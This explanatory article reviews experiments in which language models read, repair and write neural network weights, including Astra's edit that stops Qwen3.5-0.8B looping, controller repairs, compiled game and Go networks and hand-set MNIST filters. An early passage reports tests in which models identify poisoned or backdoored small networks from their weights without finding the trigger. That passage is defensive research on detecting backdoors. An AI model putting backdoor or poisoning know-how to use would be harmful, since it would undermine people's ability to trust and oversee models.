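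Kundu found, unlike the MIT study, that Opus 5.5 picked the sycophant from the weights alone in all six runs, two for each of three pairs. If the runs were independent, the probability of guessing correctly every time would be 1/64, but if the second run on a pair tends to repeat the first, it is closer to 1/8. Kundu had also supplied the vocabulary and the embedding matrix, which links each word to a direction, so Opus could check which words a changed weight favoured.

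Goworek and colleagues ran larger tests of a similar kind. Astra read the weights of small language models as plain text, without using code, and had to find the model that somebody had tampered with. It succeeded in 10 of 10 runs when the model was poisoned during its original training, in 7 of 10 when it was poisoned in extra training afterwards, and in 23 of 32 cases when the poisoning was in an adapter, a small add-on set of weights. But Astra never found the trigger for the malicious behaviour or described the behaviour itself.

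### What "understand" would require

Knowing what a network is for is different from knowing how it works. Someone who knows how a program works can predict what it will do with a new input and explain why. Apart from the copying heads, the MIT reading results concern what networks are for. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* makes a similar distinction between the local arithmetic and reliance on priors that it found and "weight-flow tracing", which means following a signal from the inputs through every layer to the output.

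Language models can trace at least some networks. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra and Opus 5.5 to translate a Breakout network into Python without running it, and both resulting programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 board states tested. By any ordinary standard, the two models understood that network. But Astra had written it, and only 815 of its 20,486 weights were nonzero. Trained networks are much less tidy. The best evidence that a model can trace one is Astra's repair of the simulated car's controller, because a map of the input layer seems unlikely to have shown Astra which weights to change.

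A harder test is to predict a trained network's outputs on particular inputs. *Weight Oracles* (2026) trained language models to do this. One model's accuracy at predicting the output of a small MLP block stuck at 45%. Because the block adds its result to its input, as in a residual stream, the output can be partly predicted from the input alone, and a predictor that used only the input reached 45.1%. The language model had learned nothing from the weights. A score on such a test therefore means little unless it is compared with the score of a predictor that doesn't use the weights.

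For the game networks, one could train two policies on versions of Breakout that differ only in which output moves the paddle in which direction. Goedecke's heatmaps should look much the same for both, because the objects appear in the same places, so a language model would have to follow the weights through the later layers to tell the policies apart. The examiner could ask the language model which way each network moves the paddle in a thousand board positions and check every answer by running the network. This would also address Maier's complaint about small samples.

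*WeightBench* makes the tests harder in other ways. Its networks range from 2,000 weights to 7 billion, and it finds that frontier agents can read small networks but cannot tell an impossible edit from a difficult one. When repairing a network, a model that cannot judge in advance whether an edit will work has to try it and see. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* warns that, as a result, an edit that raises a benchmark score may owe more to search than to understanding.

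## Repairing a trained network: the Qwen experiment and its controls

In the eighth MIT experiment, Astra had to improve Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and could try out its edits before settling on one. Qwen has an optional thinking mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before it answers. In this mode it often gets stuck in a loop, repeating a line such as "wait, let me verify" until it reaches its token limit without answering. On MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems, 93% of its replies reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. TabbyML's *Weight-Space Playground*, a web page for comparing the original model with the edited one, has recordings of the original looping on questions that the edited version finishes.

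### The diagnosis

Takehi and colleagues asked Astra to make Qwen better at mathematics without using gradients. Astra had Qwen's weights in a Python session and was limited to 10, 25 or 50 forward passes in three separate runs. It could use each pass on a batch of practice problems or on texts it had written. The practice problems came from the training sets of GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and MATH, the collection from which MATH-500 was drawn.

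Spotting that Qwen was looping took little insight. The prompt mentioned it, and so does the model card, the makers' description of Qwen. According to Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026), 85 of the first 96 practice answers ran to the token limit. It was harder to find something among the 800 million weights that Astra could change to stop the looping.

Astra wrote four pairs of short texts. One text in each pair was a piece of productive reasoning, and the other was a looping version of the same reasoning. It ran all eight through Qwen and recorded the residual stream at every token in one layer. Averaging over the looping texts gave a vector m₁, and averaging over the productive texts gave m₀. The loop direction is the difference between them, scaled to length 1:

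u = (m₁ − m₀) / ‖m₁ − m₀‖

Barry went through the released logs and found that this step took 15 minutes. Wang and colleagues report that a direction from short synthetic texts works substantially better than one from Qwen's real answers. The pairing probably helps, because both texts in a pair deal with the same problem and the subtraction cancels most of the subject matter. Real answers that loop may also differ from the others in topic and difficulty.

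### The edit

The hidden value hⱼ determines how much of column wⱼ of the matrix W an MLP adds to the residual stream, and the number uᵀwⱼ measures how much of the loop direction that column contains. Astra changed selected columns by the rule

wⱼ′ = wⱼ − α(uᵀwⱼ)u

where α is the strength of the edit. Suppose that the residual stream had only two dimensions, with u = (1, 0) and wⱼ = (0.3, 0.4). At α = 1 the column becomes (0, 0.4), so it no longer pushes the model towards looping. At α = 6 it becomes (−1.5, 0.4) and pushes five times as hard in the opposite direction. The second number stays the same in both cases.

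Astra tested several strengths on practice problems. The unedited model solved about 9% of them. Applying the rule to every column in layers 15 and 19 raised this to 33% at α = 1, 43% at α = 2 and 48% at α = 3. A control using a random direction solved 12.5%. The best version solved 55%, using α = 6 on only the 64 columns in each layer that wrote the most u on looping text.

Most accounts describe the edit as subtracting the loop direction. Novaknown, for example, explains that the two layers could then no longer write it. That would be true at α = 1, but Astra's final edit reverses the direction and amplifies it. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, confirmed this by comparing the published model with the original. On the 64 columns in each layer, the difference is

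W′ = W − 6uuᵀW

with nearly the same u in both layers. (The cosine between the two directions is 0.85, ignoring sign, and the sign makes no difference because u appears twice.)

The effect on the residual stream follows directly. Let s be the sum of hⱼ(uᵀwⱼ) over the 64 edited columns, which is the amount of u that they used to add at a given token. The layer used to add Wh, and now it adds

W′h = Wh − 6su

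so the edited columns contribute −5s along u instead of s. Syed measured the original amounts. In layer 15 they averaged 0.098 on text that looped and 0.063 on text that finished. The edit therefore takes away about 0.59 units of u per token in a loop and 0.38 units elsewhere. It pushes harder during loops, but it is far from a switch that comes on only when the model starts repeating itself. On looping text, the cosine between the residual stream and u fell from 0.214 to 0.065 at layer 15 and from 0.244 to 0.099 at layer 19.

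The 131,072 changed weights (2 × 64 × 1,024) are 0.016% of the 800 million weights given in the MIT post, or 0.015% of the 873 million that Syed counts. The files differ in 130,188 places because the other 884 changes were so small that rounding to Qwen's 16-bit weight format erased them.

The edit is less delicate than the percentage makes it sound. For comparison, Syed trained small sets of Qwen's weights by gradient descent and tested the results with a limit of 4,096 tokens. The unedited model scored 15.4% under that limit. Training 1,398 randomly chosen weights raised the score only to 16.3%, but training 139,750 raised it to 43.4%. When Syed trained about as many weights as Astra changed, their location made little difference. Training just the 140 weights with the largest gradients raised the score to 39.0%.

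### Results, budgets and hours

The 50-pass edit raised the MATH-500 score from 7.9% to 48.1% and the GSM8K score from 13.8% to 67.1%. It also raised the score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions such as a word limit, from 21.0% to 62.3%. The smaller budgets improved the mathematics scores much less.

| Forward passes allowed | MATH-500 (%) | MATH-500 answers at the token limit (%) | IFEval (%) |
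|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 7.9 | 93.0 | 21.0 |
| 10 | 12.3 | 87.2 | 49.0 |
| 25 | 14.1 | 86.4 | 39.9 |
| 50 | 48.1 | 33.1 | 62.3 |

(The unedited model's 7.9% is slightly more than the 7% of answers that stopped before the limit. Syed explains that the score counts the last boxed answer even if the reply never finished.)

Other people have measured the 50-pass edit and got similar results. On MATH-500, Barry's run gave 50.9%, a replication by Jonathan Coletti gave 50.2%, and Syed's gave 55.7% by the MIT way of counting, or 52.1% counting only finished answers. There is no serious doubt that this edit works under these settings.

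It is less certain that another run would find an equally good edit. Maier points out that Astra had only one run per budget and scored worse on IFEval with 25 passes than with 10. *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gave Astra the same kind of task three times, with 50 passes each, and the edits raised MATH-500 scores by 29.45, 5.00 and 27.30 points. With that much variation between runs, the table cannot show that Astra needed more than 25 passes. Kundu used Claude Opus 5.5 instead of Astra and reached 51.4% with 10 passes, 55.2% with 25 and 58.1% with 50.

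Reports of how much work the repair took also vary, mainly because they refer to different parts of the 50-pass run. Franzen's 20.3 hours cover the whole run, including the service outage. Barry found that Astra had its final edit after about 10 hours and spent the last 17 passes only re-testing it. Of the 33 passes it took to find the edit, 28 went into choosing the columns and the strength, which took about 8 hours, and the other five went into the diagnosis and the loop direction. The "80 Python executions" in some reports are pieces of code that Astra ran, most of which did not use up a forward pass.

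### The same model with thinking turned off

On 3 November, one day after the MIT post, someone opened issue 4 in the GitHub repository that holds the experiment's logs. Radar Digital's *GPT-6 Astra fixes Qwen flaw without retraining at MIT* (2026) names him as the researcher Carlos Toledo. He had first repeated the baseline measurement and got 7.2%, with 93.1% of answers reaching the token limit. He then ran the same unedited model with thinking mode off and the other settings that Qwen's makers recommend for non-thinking mode. It scored between 44.0% and 51.7%, depending on how he counted answers, and 6 of its 2,000 replies reached the token limit, compared with about 1,860 before.

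Thinking mode is off by default in this model, and the model card warns that the 0.8B version is more likely than the larger versions to enter loops when thinking is on. Novaknown, which traced the exchange, lists two more ways the experiment's settings differed from the card. The card recommends a temperature of 1.0 for thinking mode (temperature controls how randomly the model picks its next token), but Takehi and colleagues used 0.6. It also recommends a limit of 81,920 tokens for competition mathematics, and they used 32,768.

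They replied in the FAQ of their post that they had tested "a reasonable setting where the model loops". They acknowledged that the unedited model scores higher without thinking, but wrote that this "does not fix the weights". This is a fair defence of the experiment, which was meant to test whether a language model could find and remove a fault, and so needed a model that had one. But the sixfold improvement is still a poor measure of what a user gains, because a user could have had most of it by leaving the thinking setting alone.

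Coletti's replication has the most useful comparison, because it tested both versions of the model in both modes. These are the scores on MATH-500:

| | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited Qwen | 7.4% | 45.8% |
| Edited Qwen | 50.2% | 43.6% |

Switching from the default to the edited model with thinking on gains a user 4.4 points, but installing the edited model with thinking off loses 2.2 points (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 4.3). The losses on GSM8K and IFEval were 1.4 and 1.7 points. Syed also found that the edited model with thinking off scored lower on MATH-500, 37.2% against 41.0%, but slightly higher on GSM8K and a coding test. These side effects are small, and the evidence for them is mixed.

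The edited model's score also depends on the token limit. Its median answer in Syed's run took 23,000 tokens. It would score 27.5% if its answers had to finish within 16,000 tokens, and 6.7% if they had to finish within 4,000. Toledo's unedited model, with thinking off, scored 30.0% within 8,000 tokens.

Temperature explains another part of the gap. Kundu's edits rescaled the final step before Qwen's output, and this multiplies every next-token score by the same number c. The probability of a token with score z is proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature, so multiplying the scores by c has the same effect as using a temperature of T/c. With T = 0.6, for example, a c of 0.6 would give an effective temperature of 1.0, the value on the model card. When Kundu tested this rescaling alone, it raised the MATH-500 score from 6.7% to between 20.9% and 22.1%, about a third of the gain from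 the full edits. It also produced nearly all of the gain on IFEval, which Takehi and colleagues had described as the edit generalising to instruction following.

### Removing an obstacle and adding an ability

With thinking on, Qwen fails at mathematics mostly because it gets stuck in loops, not because it can't work out the answers. Takehi and colleagues acknowledge in the body of their post, but not in their summary, that fixing the loops "lets the model finish answers it could already work out".

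The thinking-off results are direct evidence, since the unedited model already solves over 40% of the problems in that mode and the edit doesn't raise that score. Syed's results suggest that looping was still keeping the model from showing some of its ability after Astra's edit, because 32% of answers still hit the limit. Adding one of Syed's trained edits at half strength reduced this to 8% and raised the score to 62.2%, about 10 points above Astra's edit alone. (Syed chose half strength using MATH-500 itself, but quarter strength also reached 59.8%.) This trained edit left the thinking-off score unchanged, so this improvement also seems to come from answers that the model could now complete.

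A result from Hu and colleagues fits the same explanation. They had Astra edit Qwen separately for mathematics and for SciBench, a set of university-level science problems. The edit for SciBench raised the SciBench score by 17.11 points, while the edit for mathematics raised the same score by 20.10. This is easier to explain if both edits removed the same obstacle than if each added knowledge of its subject.

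To test what happens without such an obstacle, Takehi and colleagues used Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely loops. Before any edit, only 8.5% of its answers hit the limit. Given the same task, Astra raised the model's MATH-500 score from 6.8% to at most 7.7%, and described the gain as "not established" in its own report. Kundu's attempt with Opus 5.5 changed the score by −0.8 points, with a confidence interval that included zero.

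Hu and colleagues also tried Qwen3.5-9B, which has about eleven times as many weights as the 0.8B model. This helps because one small model that is bad at mathematics would be weak evidence that direct editing can't add an ability. The larger model already scores 97.7% on MATH-500, so it had little room to improve. MedXpertQA, a test of medical knowledge, is more informative because the model scores only 34.57% there. Astra's best candidate lowered this to 33.46%, and Astra kept the original weights. It did the same for four of the seven tests on the larger model and two of seven on the smaller one. The 9B edits it kept raised scores by 1.5 to 3 points. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the rise from 1.54% to 3.08% is consistent with solving two problems out of 65 instead of one.

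Practice scores predicted test scores poorly in these runs. One edit to the 9B model gained 29.69 points on practice mathematics problems but lost 0.35 points on the test. Astra tried many candidates on small batches, and the best of many noisy scores is usually too high. It often detected this in further checks and discarded edits whose gains disappeared, including this one.

So far, every large gain in mathematics from editing a language model's weights has come from Qwen3.5-0.8B in thinking mode, which had a serious looping problem to fix. These results don't rule out that a language model could add mathematical ability by editing weights, because the searches were short and Takehi and colleagues tried only one model without a serious looping problem.

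### Barry's linear program and the steering vector

After finding the loop direction and the two layers, Astra still had to decide which columns to change and by how much. This means choosing one number per column, vⱼ, which is −α(uᵀwⱼ) for the columns Astra edited and zero for the rest. At a token with hidden values h, the edit adds (v · h)u to the residual stream. Astra chose v by trial and error, but Barry realised that v could be computed with a linear program instead.

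A linear program finds the lowest value of a linear cost while satisfying a list of linear inequalities. Barry collected some of Qwen's own answers and marked tokens deep inside a loop as looping and tokens well before any loop as productive. His program then looks for the v with the smallest sum of absolute values |v₁| + |v₂| + … such that

v · h ≤ −δ for every looping token

−ε ≤ v · h ≤ ε for every productive token

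The upper line requires a push of at least δ away from the loop direction, and the lower one allows almost no push where the reasoning is going well. No v can satisfy thousands of these conditions at once, so the program is allowed to violate some of them at a penalty.

With two columns, the solution can be found by hand. Let δ = 1 and ε = 0.1, and suppose one looping token has hidden values (1, 2) and one productive token has hidden values (1, 0). The acceptable choice with the smallest total absolute value is v = (0, −0.5), which pushes the looping token by the required −1 and has no effect on the productive one. Setting v = (−1, 0) would push both tokens by −1. Minimising absolute values tends to produce zeros like the one in the first column, so the program selects the columns as well as the amounts.

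Barry kept the eight strongest columns in each layer and solved the program again for those. Each solution took about a minute with software he wrote for a graphics processor. He tested one version with Astra's direction and another with a direction from Qwen's own answers, which a simple repetition detector had sorted into looping and productive parts.

| | Changed weights | MATH-500 (%) | GSM8K (%) | IFEval (%) |
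|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0 | 7.0 | 14.1 | 22.9 |
| Astra's edit | 130,188 | 50.9 | 68.2 | 61.9 |
| Linear program, Astra's direction | 16,291 | 51.7 | 69.6 | 59.7 |
| Linear program, detector's direction | 16,271 | 47.8 | 65.4 | 60.4 |

With Astra's direction, the program does about as well as Astra while changing an eighth as many weights. With the detector's direction, it does worse on mathematics, which agrees with what Wang and colleagues found about synthetic texts, but the difference is small. A repetition detector and a standard optimization technique recovered nearly all of the improvement without a language model.

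But they did so with help from Astra's answer. Barry used the layers Astra had chosen and knew from its logs that a change along a single direction would work. His result shows that the 8-hour search was unnecessary, but not that a linear program could have found the repair from the looping model alone. To show that, someone would have to let a conventional method choose the layers too, preferably on a model whose fault nobody has diagnosed.

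Barry reports that a steering vector, applied while the model runs, has the same effect as the edit. Wang and colleagues replaced v with a trained "sensing vector", which sets how strongly to push along u at each token. This vector worked better than Astra's version.

Many of the weights that gradient descent favoured in Syed's trained edits belong to a few channels in Qwen's first three layers whose values hardly vary from token to token. Qwen's linear layers have no biases, so changing the output of a nearly constant channel is a way of adding one. Syed tested this by adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model. With these vectors, the model scored 45.8% on 96 problems, compared with 42.7% with the edit they imitate and 11.5% with neither.

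### Would a researcher have done the same?

Goedecke thinks a competent human researcher could and would have taken the same steps as Astra. He compares them to the method used by Heretic, an open-source tool that removes a language model's tendency to refuse requests by finding a direction associated with refusing and suppressing it in the weights. Astra's procedure is close to this, but it targets looping instead of refusing.

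The comparison is convincing about the method, but Goedecke gets the fault wrong. He writes that Qwen got stuck in loops after 32,000 tokens and could solve every problem that needed fewer. The loops had started long before that point, which was only where Takehi and colleagues cut the replies off. Under Syed's 4,096-token limit, the model almost never finished thinking, and with thinking off it finished nearly every problem in under 32,768 tokens.

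Nobody has given a human researcher the same task with the same 50 passes, so neither Goedecke's view nor the MIT claim that Astra does better than people rests on a measurement. The other attempts suggest that the fault can be fixed in many ways. In the three runs by Hu and colleagues, Astra edited layer 23, the last one, each time instead of returning to layers 15 and 19. Its best edit there changed 1,023 weights in a single column. Opus 5.5, which Kundu allowed to edit the output stage as well, rescaled the output and adjusted how readily Qwen produced the word "Wait" and the marker that ends its thinking. Counting Syed's constant vectors in the first three layers, there are at least four places where an edit can stop most of the loops.

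A researcher would therefore have needed to find only one of the many edits that work, not the same one as Astra. That makes the task easier than it first appears, but not trivial, since Astra's random direction failed and one of its later runs gained only 5 points. Astra did competent research on a known kind of problem. Without a person directing the steps, it formed a hypothesis, built contrasting texts to isolate the cause, tried a random control and re-tested the result before submitting it.

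### The car that could not get over the strip

Experiment 4, the other repair in the MIT post, involved no search. In Kinetix, a physics simulation, a car has to jump over a red strip to reach a blue box, and it must first back up to get a run at the ramp. A controller trained with PPO drove straight into the ramp and stalled, failing all 256 test episodes. Astra worked without Python here, so Honnibal's objection to the Qwen result does not apply. After Astra's single reply, which changed 3.5% of the weights, the car backed up, jumped the strip and succeeded in all 1,024 episodes.

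By a common rule of thumb, an event that never occurs in n independent trials probably has a true rate below 3/n. The original controller succeeded in none of 256 trials, so its success rate was probably below 3/256, or 1.2%. The repaired controller failed in none of 1,024, so its failure rate is probably below 3/1,024, or 0.3%. Chance can't account for a change of that size, but as Maier notes, this is one edit to one controller.

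Kundu repeated the experiment on two other controllers, using Opus 5.5. In MountainCar, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, and the trained controller never reached the flag. In LunarLander, the controller hovered and never landed. One edit to each raised the success rate from 0% to 100% in MountainCar and from 0% to 85.6% in LunarLander, again over 1,024 episodes.

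Kundu examined the edited networks and found that each implemented a textbook controller. For MountainCar, the textbook rule is to push in whichever direction the car is already moving. A model that has learned this rule can write it into a few weights and make them strong enough to override the rest of the network, without identifying why the old controller failed. Astra may have done something similar with its car. It changed only 3.5% of the weights, but that doesn't rule this out, because a simple rule needs far fewer than the roughly 6,000 weights it changed. If so, the repair is weaker evidence that Astra can trace a trained network than the success rate suggests.

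This repair also differs from the one to Qwen. No setting would have made the original controller succeed, and nothing indicates that it could already make the jump. Astra seems to have supplied a missing behaviour, which it could not do for Gemma, probably because this behaviour was simple. The car should back up before it drives at the ramp, which anyone who understands the level can say in a sentence. Solving competition mathematics is too complex for anyone to write down how to do it in a sentence or in 6,000 weights.

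## Writing a network from nothing: compiled algorithms and learned ones

Astra may have repaired the car's controller by adding one simple rule to a trained network. In experiments 5 and 6, it instead started with all weights at zero and wrote networks that play three arcade games and Go. These are compiled networks, in which the designer chooses an algorithm and then sets the weights so that a forward pass carries it out. In a learned network, training sets the weights, and finding out what algorithm they implement requires studying the network afterwards.

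People compiled small networks by hand long before language models could. A common exercise is exclusive or (XOR), which gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The blog Rami's Ramblings describes an XOR network with three hidden units, small enough that a person can work out its weights on paper. For transformers, a programming language called Tracr automates the job by compiling the user's program directly into weights, as the blog post *weight oracles notes* explains.

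### A paddle rule as weights

According to Maier, Astra's program for Breakout computes where the ball will land and moves the paddle there. A simplified case shows how a rule like this becomes weights. Suppose that the ball is two rows above the paddle and moves one column sideways for every row it falls. If it was in column a one step ago and is in column b now, it will land in column b + 2(b − a), which is 3b − 2a. With the paddle in column p, two hidden units are enough to compare the positions:

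h₁ = max(0, 3b − 2a − p)

h₂ = max(0, −3b + 2a + p)

The first hidden value, h₁, is positive when the ball will land to the right of the paddle, and the second, h₂, is positive when it will land to the left. The network scores "right" as h₁, "left" as h₂, and "stay" as a constant 0.5, set by a bias. If the ball has moved from column 3 to column 4 and the paddle is in column 5, the ball will land in column 6, so h₁ = 1, h₂ = 0, and "right" has the highest score. If the paddle were already in column 6, both hidden values would be 0 and "stay" would have the highest score.

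Every number in the rule has become a weight or a bias, and none of them came from examples of play. A real game network, however, receives a 1 or a 0 for each cell of the board rather than column numbers. Since the paddle's row contains a single 1, multiplying each cell in that row by its column number and adding the results gives the paddle's column. In the first hidden unit, the weight for a paddle in column 7 is therefore −7.

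The factor of 2 is right only when the ball is two rows up, so the full rule needs a separate case for each height. Networks can handle cases with units such as max(0, x + y − 1). If x and y are each 0 or 1, this unit outputs 1 only when both are 1, for example when the ball is in row 4 and moving right. Bounces off the side walls need more cases. The work is tedious but not difficult, and a single wrong sign can ruin the player. Astra had to get about 20,000 numbers right in one reply without testing them, although most could stay at zero.

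### Three arcade games

The games come from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games on a 10 × 10 grid. Astra wrote one network per game, and Takehi and colleagues compared each network's score over 1,000 episodes with that of a network they had trained with PPO for 500 million steps.

| Game | Astra's network | PPO after 500 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 517.4 | 25.3 |
| Asterix | 53.2 | 55.2 |
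| Seaquest | 53.1 | 88.9 |

Accounts of the experiment give two figures for PPO's training. Takehi and colleagues write in their summary that Astra's networks outplay PPO networks trained for 100 million steps, and Barry repeats this. Maier's scores, shown in the table, are for 500 million. Honnibal explains in a footnote that both figures are right. Astra's networks beat PPO at 100 million steps, but by 500 million PPO had overtaken them in Asterix and Seaquest, and they won only at Breakout. The summary doesn't mention that PPO overtook them.

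The twentyfold gap in Breakout scores overstates the difference in skill. In the standard MinAtar version, each brick is worth one point, a new wall of 30 bricks appears when the last one is gone, and the episode ends at the first miss. If each return breaks about one brick, a player that catches the ball with probability q scores q/(1 − q) on average. The PPO network's score of 25.3 then corresponds to catching 96.2% of balls, and a score of 517.4 to catching 99.8%. The PPO network had mostly learned to play, but on average it lost before clearing the first wall.

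A rule that predicts exactly where the ball will land is close to a complete strategy for Breakout. Seaquest is harder to reduce to a rule because the player's submarine has to shoot enemies, pick up divers and surface before its oxygen runs out, and these aims compete. Astra's network scored about 60% as much as PPO's on Seaquest, plausibly because training found good compromises between these aims that Astra's program did not contain.

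This is a general weakness of compiled networks. *Generating Interpretable Networks using Hypernetworks* (2023) points out that encoding known algorithms produces networks that are interpretable by definition, but makes discovering a new algorithm less likely. The paper instead used a hypernetwork, a network that generates the weights of another, to search for algorithms. One task was to add up the absolute values of some numbers. A programmer would probably compute each absolute value as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). The search found three algorithms, some less intuitive than others, though the researchers could make sense of all three in hindsight.

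The two sides of the MinAtar comparison also had different information. Astra had each game's source code as well as its rules, although Barry describes it as having only the rules. Astra could therefore work out exactly how the ball would move, while PPO had to learn this by playing. The experiment shows that Astra can make good use of a full description of a small game, but it provides little evidence about games that nobody has fully described. With only one network per game, it also can't show how often Astra would do as well.

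### Go on a small board

In Go, players take turns placing stones. The empty points next to a group of stones are its liberties, and a group with no liberties is removed from the board. A group with one liberty is in atari, so the opponent can capture it on the next move. An eye is an empty point that a group surrounds, and a group with two eyes is safe. Maier reports that Astra's program for the 9 × 9 board tracks liberties, groups in atari and eyes. Astra used Python to turn the program into 1.5 million weights.

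In one version of the experiment, Astra could not run the network before submitting it, while in another it could run 50 forward passes. According to Toumbourou, Astra had the network play practice games, analysed its losses and edited the weights. Takehi and colleagues then tested the networks in 2,000 games against each of two small PPO networks. They also tested them against a PPO network that was the same size as Astra's and had trained on 20.5 million games.

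| Opponent | Games won with no passes (%) | Games won with 50 passes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Two small PPO networks | 54–55 | 81–84 |
| PPO network of equal size | 26–43 | 70–79 |

The margin of error on 2,000 games is about two percentage points, so even 54% is a real advantage over the small networks. Against the network of equal size, the untested network lost most of its games, while the one Astra had tested and corrected won most of them. Feedback from play therefore seems to have mattered a lot, as it does in reinforcement learning, although Astra used far fewer rounds of it. The size of the effect is uncertain because Astra wrote only one network for each budget, and one may have had a better design.

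Takehi and colleagues trained all the opponent networks themselves. Without a match against an established Go program, the win rates don't show how well Astra's network plays by any outside standard.

The way the networks chose their moves may also have helped Astra. Each network sampled its moves, turning its scores into probabilities and drawing a move at random according to them. With the scores 1, 0.5 and 0 from the paddle example, the best move would come up only 51% of the time. Multiplying all three scores by 20 would raise this to more than 99.9% without changing their order. Anyone who writes weights directly can make the scores this large, whereas PPO usually leaves some randomness in a network because training requires exploration. A rematch in which both sides always play their highest-scoring move would show whether this mattered.

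### The missing baseline

Maier's main criticism of the two experiments is that they lack "the obvious baseline: the same heuristic written as ordinary code". The paddle rule is a few lines of Python, and running it over the same 1,000 episodes would separate the quality of Astra's strategy from how well the weights implement it. If the code also scored about 517 at Breakout, Astra's advantage over PPO would come entirely from the strategy, and the weights would implement it faithfully. If the code scored higher, the gap would measure how many points Astra lost by encoding the strategy in weights.

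The answer is already partly known for Breakout. Goworek and colleagues tested Python translations of an Astra-written network, and these always chose the same move as the network, so ordinary code can evidently play as well as that network. Running the missing baseline on Go would be more informative, because the program is much longer and the weights have more room to depart from it.

Ordinary code can also handle much harder games than these. Jiayi Weng, formerly of OpenAI, argued for this approach in *Learning Beyond Gradients* (2026), six months before the MIT post. In Weng's method, a coding agent writes a game-playing program, then repeatedly studies its failures and edits the code. OpenAI's Codex used this method to write a player for a battle level of VizDoom, a research version of the 3D shooter *Doom*. The player uses standard numerical and image-processing libraries, with no map,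 no list of object positions and no neural network training. Weng considers this method of improvement a successor to reinforcement learning.

Weng's loop is nearly the same as Astra's loop for Go, except that the agent edits code instead of weights. Code is easier to read and correct, so someone who wants only a good player has little reason to compile one into weights. But gradient descent can further train a compiled network, and an engineer can connect one to a learned network, as Kim's language model does on a larger scale. The arcade and Go results don't test either use.

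### Handwritten digits

Games have rules that a language model can look up. Recognising a handwritten 7 is different, because nobody can list all the ways in which people write one. Toumbourou gave Claude Fable 5.2 this problem, using MNIST, a standard collection of small images of the digits 0 to 9. The network was a small convolutional one, which slides filters (little grids of weights) across an image and records how well each patch matches. It had two layers of filters and a final layer that scores the ten digits:

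(8 × 25 + 8) + (16 × 8 × 25 + 16) + (256 × 10 + 10) = 5,994 weights

Claude had to write code that set all of them. It could not use fitting, regression or searching, but it could draw filters and digit templates from formulas or strokes. After each attempt, a test program ran the network on 10,000 training images and reported the loss, the accuracy and a confusion matrix, a table of how often the network mistook each digit for each of the others. Claude had 50 attempts and never saw the separate test images. The rules were stricter than in the Go experiment because Claude had no practice runs of its own and no PyTorch, the usual software for building networks.

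In the best run, the first attempt classified 71% of the training images correctly. The confusion matrix showed that it had mistaken 312 fives for sixes and 271 twos for eights. The final networks of the three runs scored 91.3%, 88.3% and 91.2% on the test images, and all three were still improving when the attempts ran out. Toumbourou notes that these scores are close to what training with Adam achieves after 50 gradient steps. But a gradient step on a network this small takes a fraction of a second, and training can continue past 50. LeNet-5, a convolutional network that Yann LeCun and colleagues trained in 1998, classified about 99% of the same test images correctly, though it was ten times as large and learned from more images.

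Claude's first filters detected lines at four angles. A filter for vertical lines can be as simple as the row (−1, 2, −1). On three pixels with ink only in the middle it gives 2, and on three inked pixels it gives 0, so it responds to thin strokes but not to solid areas. The second layer recorded where such strokes occurred, and the final layer compared them with hand-drawn templates of the ten digits. Two of the runs soon added detectors for loops and corners, and the third used detectors for the ends of strokes.

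Toumbourou likens this to computer vision in the 1990s, when engineers designed features by hand and trained only the classifier that used them. He quotes LeCun's 1998 description of designing features as "a daunting task which, unfortunately, must be redone for each new problem". Learned features removed that task, and Claude took it up again. Toumbourou found something very similar in Astra's Go network. This fits Maier's description, since liberties, atari and eyes are concepts that Go programmers used to code by hand. Sutton's Bitter Lesson concerns whether such features can keep up with learned ones as computing power grows.

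The 1990s comparison also applies to the classifier, because Claude did not rely only on what it already knew about digits. It spent 22, 24 and 27 of its 50 attempts in the three runs on measurements. The confusion matrix makes this possible. If a network answers 1 when a detector fires and 0 when it doesn't, the matrix shows how many images of each digit set the detector off. Claude could then turn such frequencies into weights. Under a simple method called naive Bayes, a feature that appears in a fraction p of the images of a digit gets the weight

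w = ln(p / (1 − p))

in that digit's score. If 90% of sevens and 10% of ones had a bar across the top, the bar would add 2.2 to the score for 7 and subtract 2.2 from the score for 1.

In the best run, test accuracy had reached 83% by attempt 18 and was 89% at attempt 31, when Claude rebuilt the classifier from frequencies it had measured in the training images. A naive Bayes classifier normally learns its weights this way. So although Claude obeyed the ban on fitting, its final network was partly learned from data, and the experiment is weaker evidence for pure weight writing than the phrase "by hand" suggests.

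Toumbourou ends by writing that "there's a lot to learn from watching LLMs work". An engineer of the 1990s would have learned very little from the filters and templates, but Claude's use of the confusion matrix as a measuring instrument is more original.

### A language model that is mostly tables

For language, the features that people can describe cover even less of the task. Kim therefore combined written and learned weights. Google's Gemini 4 Neon designed a program that reads 31.8 billion tokens of text, counts which tokens tend to follow which contexts, and stores the results in 7.96 GiB of tables. The tables make up over 97% of the finished model's stored bytes and stay fixed during training. Gradient descent then trains a transformer with 103 million weights that reads from the tables after its fourth layer and again when it produces its output.

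The model has 18 channels, each of which offers a short list of likely next tokens with scores. Five of them use the last one to five tokens. Others skip over some tokens, group synonyms, or use associations between concepts, and four search for patterns in the current document instead of using the stored counts. After "the capital of France is", for example, a channel that uses the last five tokens might offer "Paris", while one that uses only "is" would offer common words such as "a" and "the". The transformer learns how heavily to weight each channel at each position.

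Kim measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words that the model is choosing between. The model with tables reached 46.4 on unseen documents. A model with the same transformer design and about the same number of trained weights, but no tables, reached 52.1. Kim estimates that the tables help about as much as making the network 1.5 times larger. The estimate uses a published scaling law in which the loss, the logarithm of the perplexity, is proportional to N to the power −0.076, where N is the number of weights:

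(ln 46.4 / ln 52.1)^(−1/0.076) ≈ 1.5

By this estimate, the tables help the model about as much as 50 million extra trained weights would. At two bytes each, those weights would take up 0.1 GB, while the tables take up about 8.5 GB. The tables are a poor use of storage but a better use of computing power, because the model looks up only a few entries at a time. Cutting the tables down to their most frequent entries made the perplexity worse at every step, so larger tables might help more.

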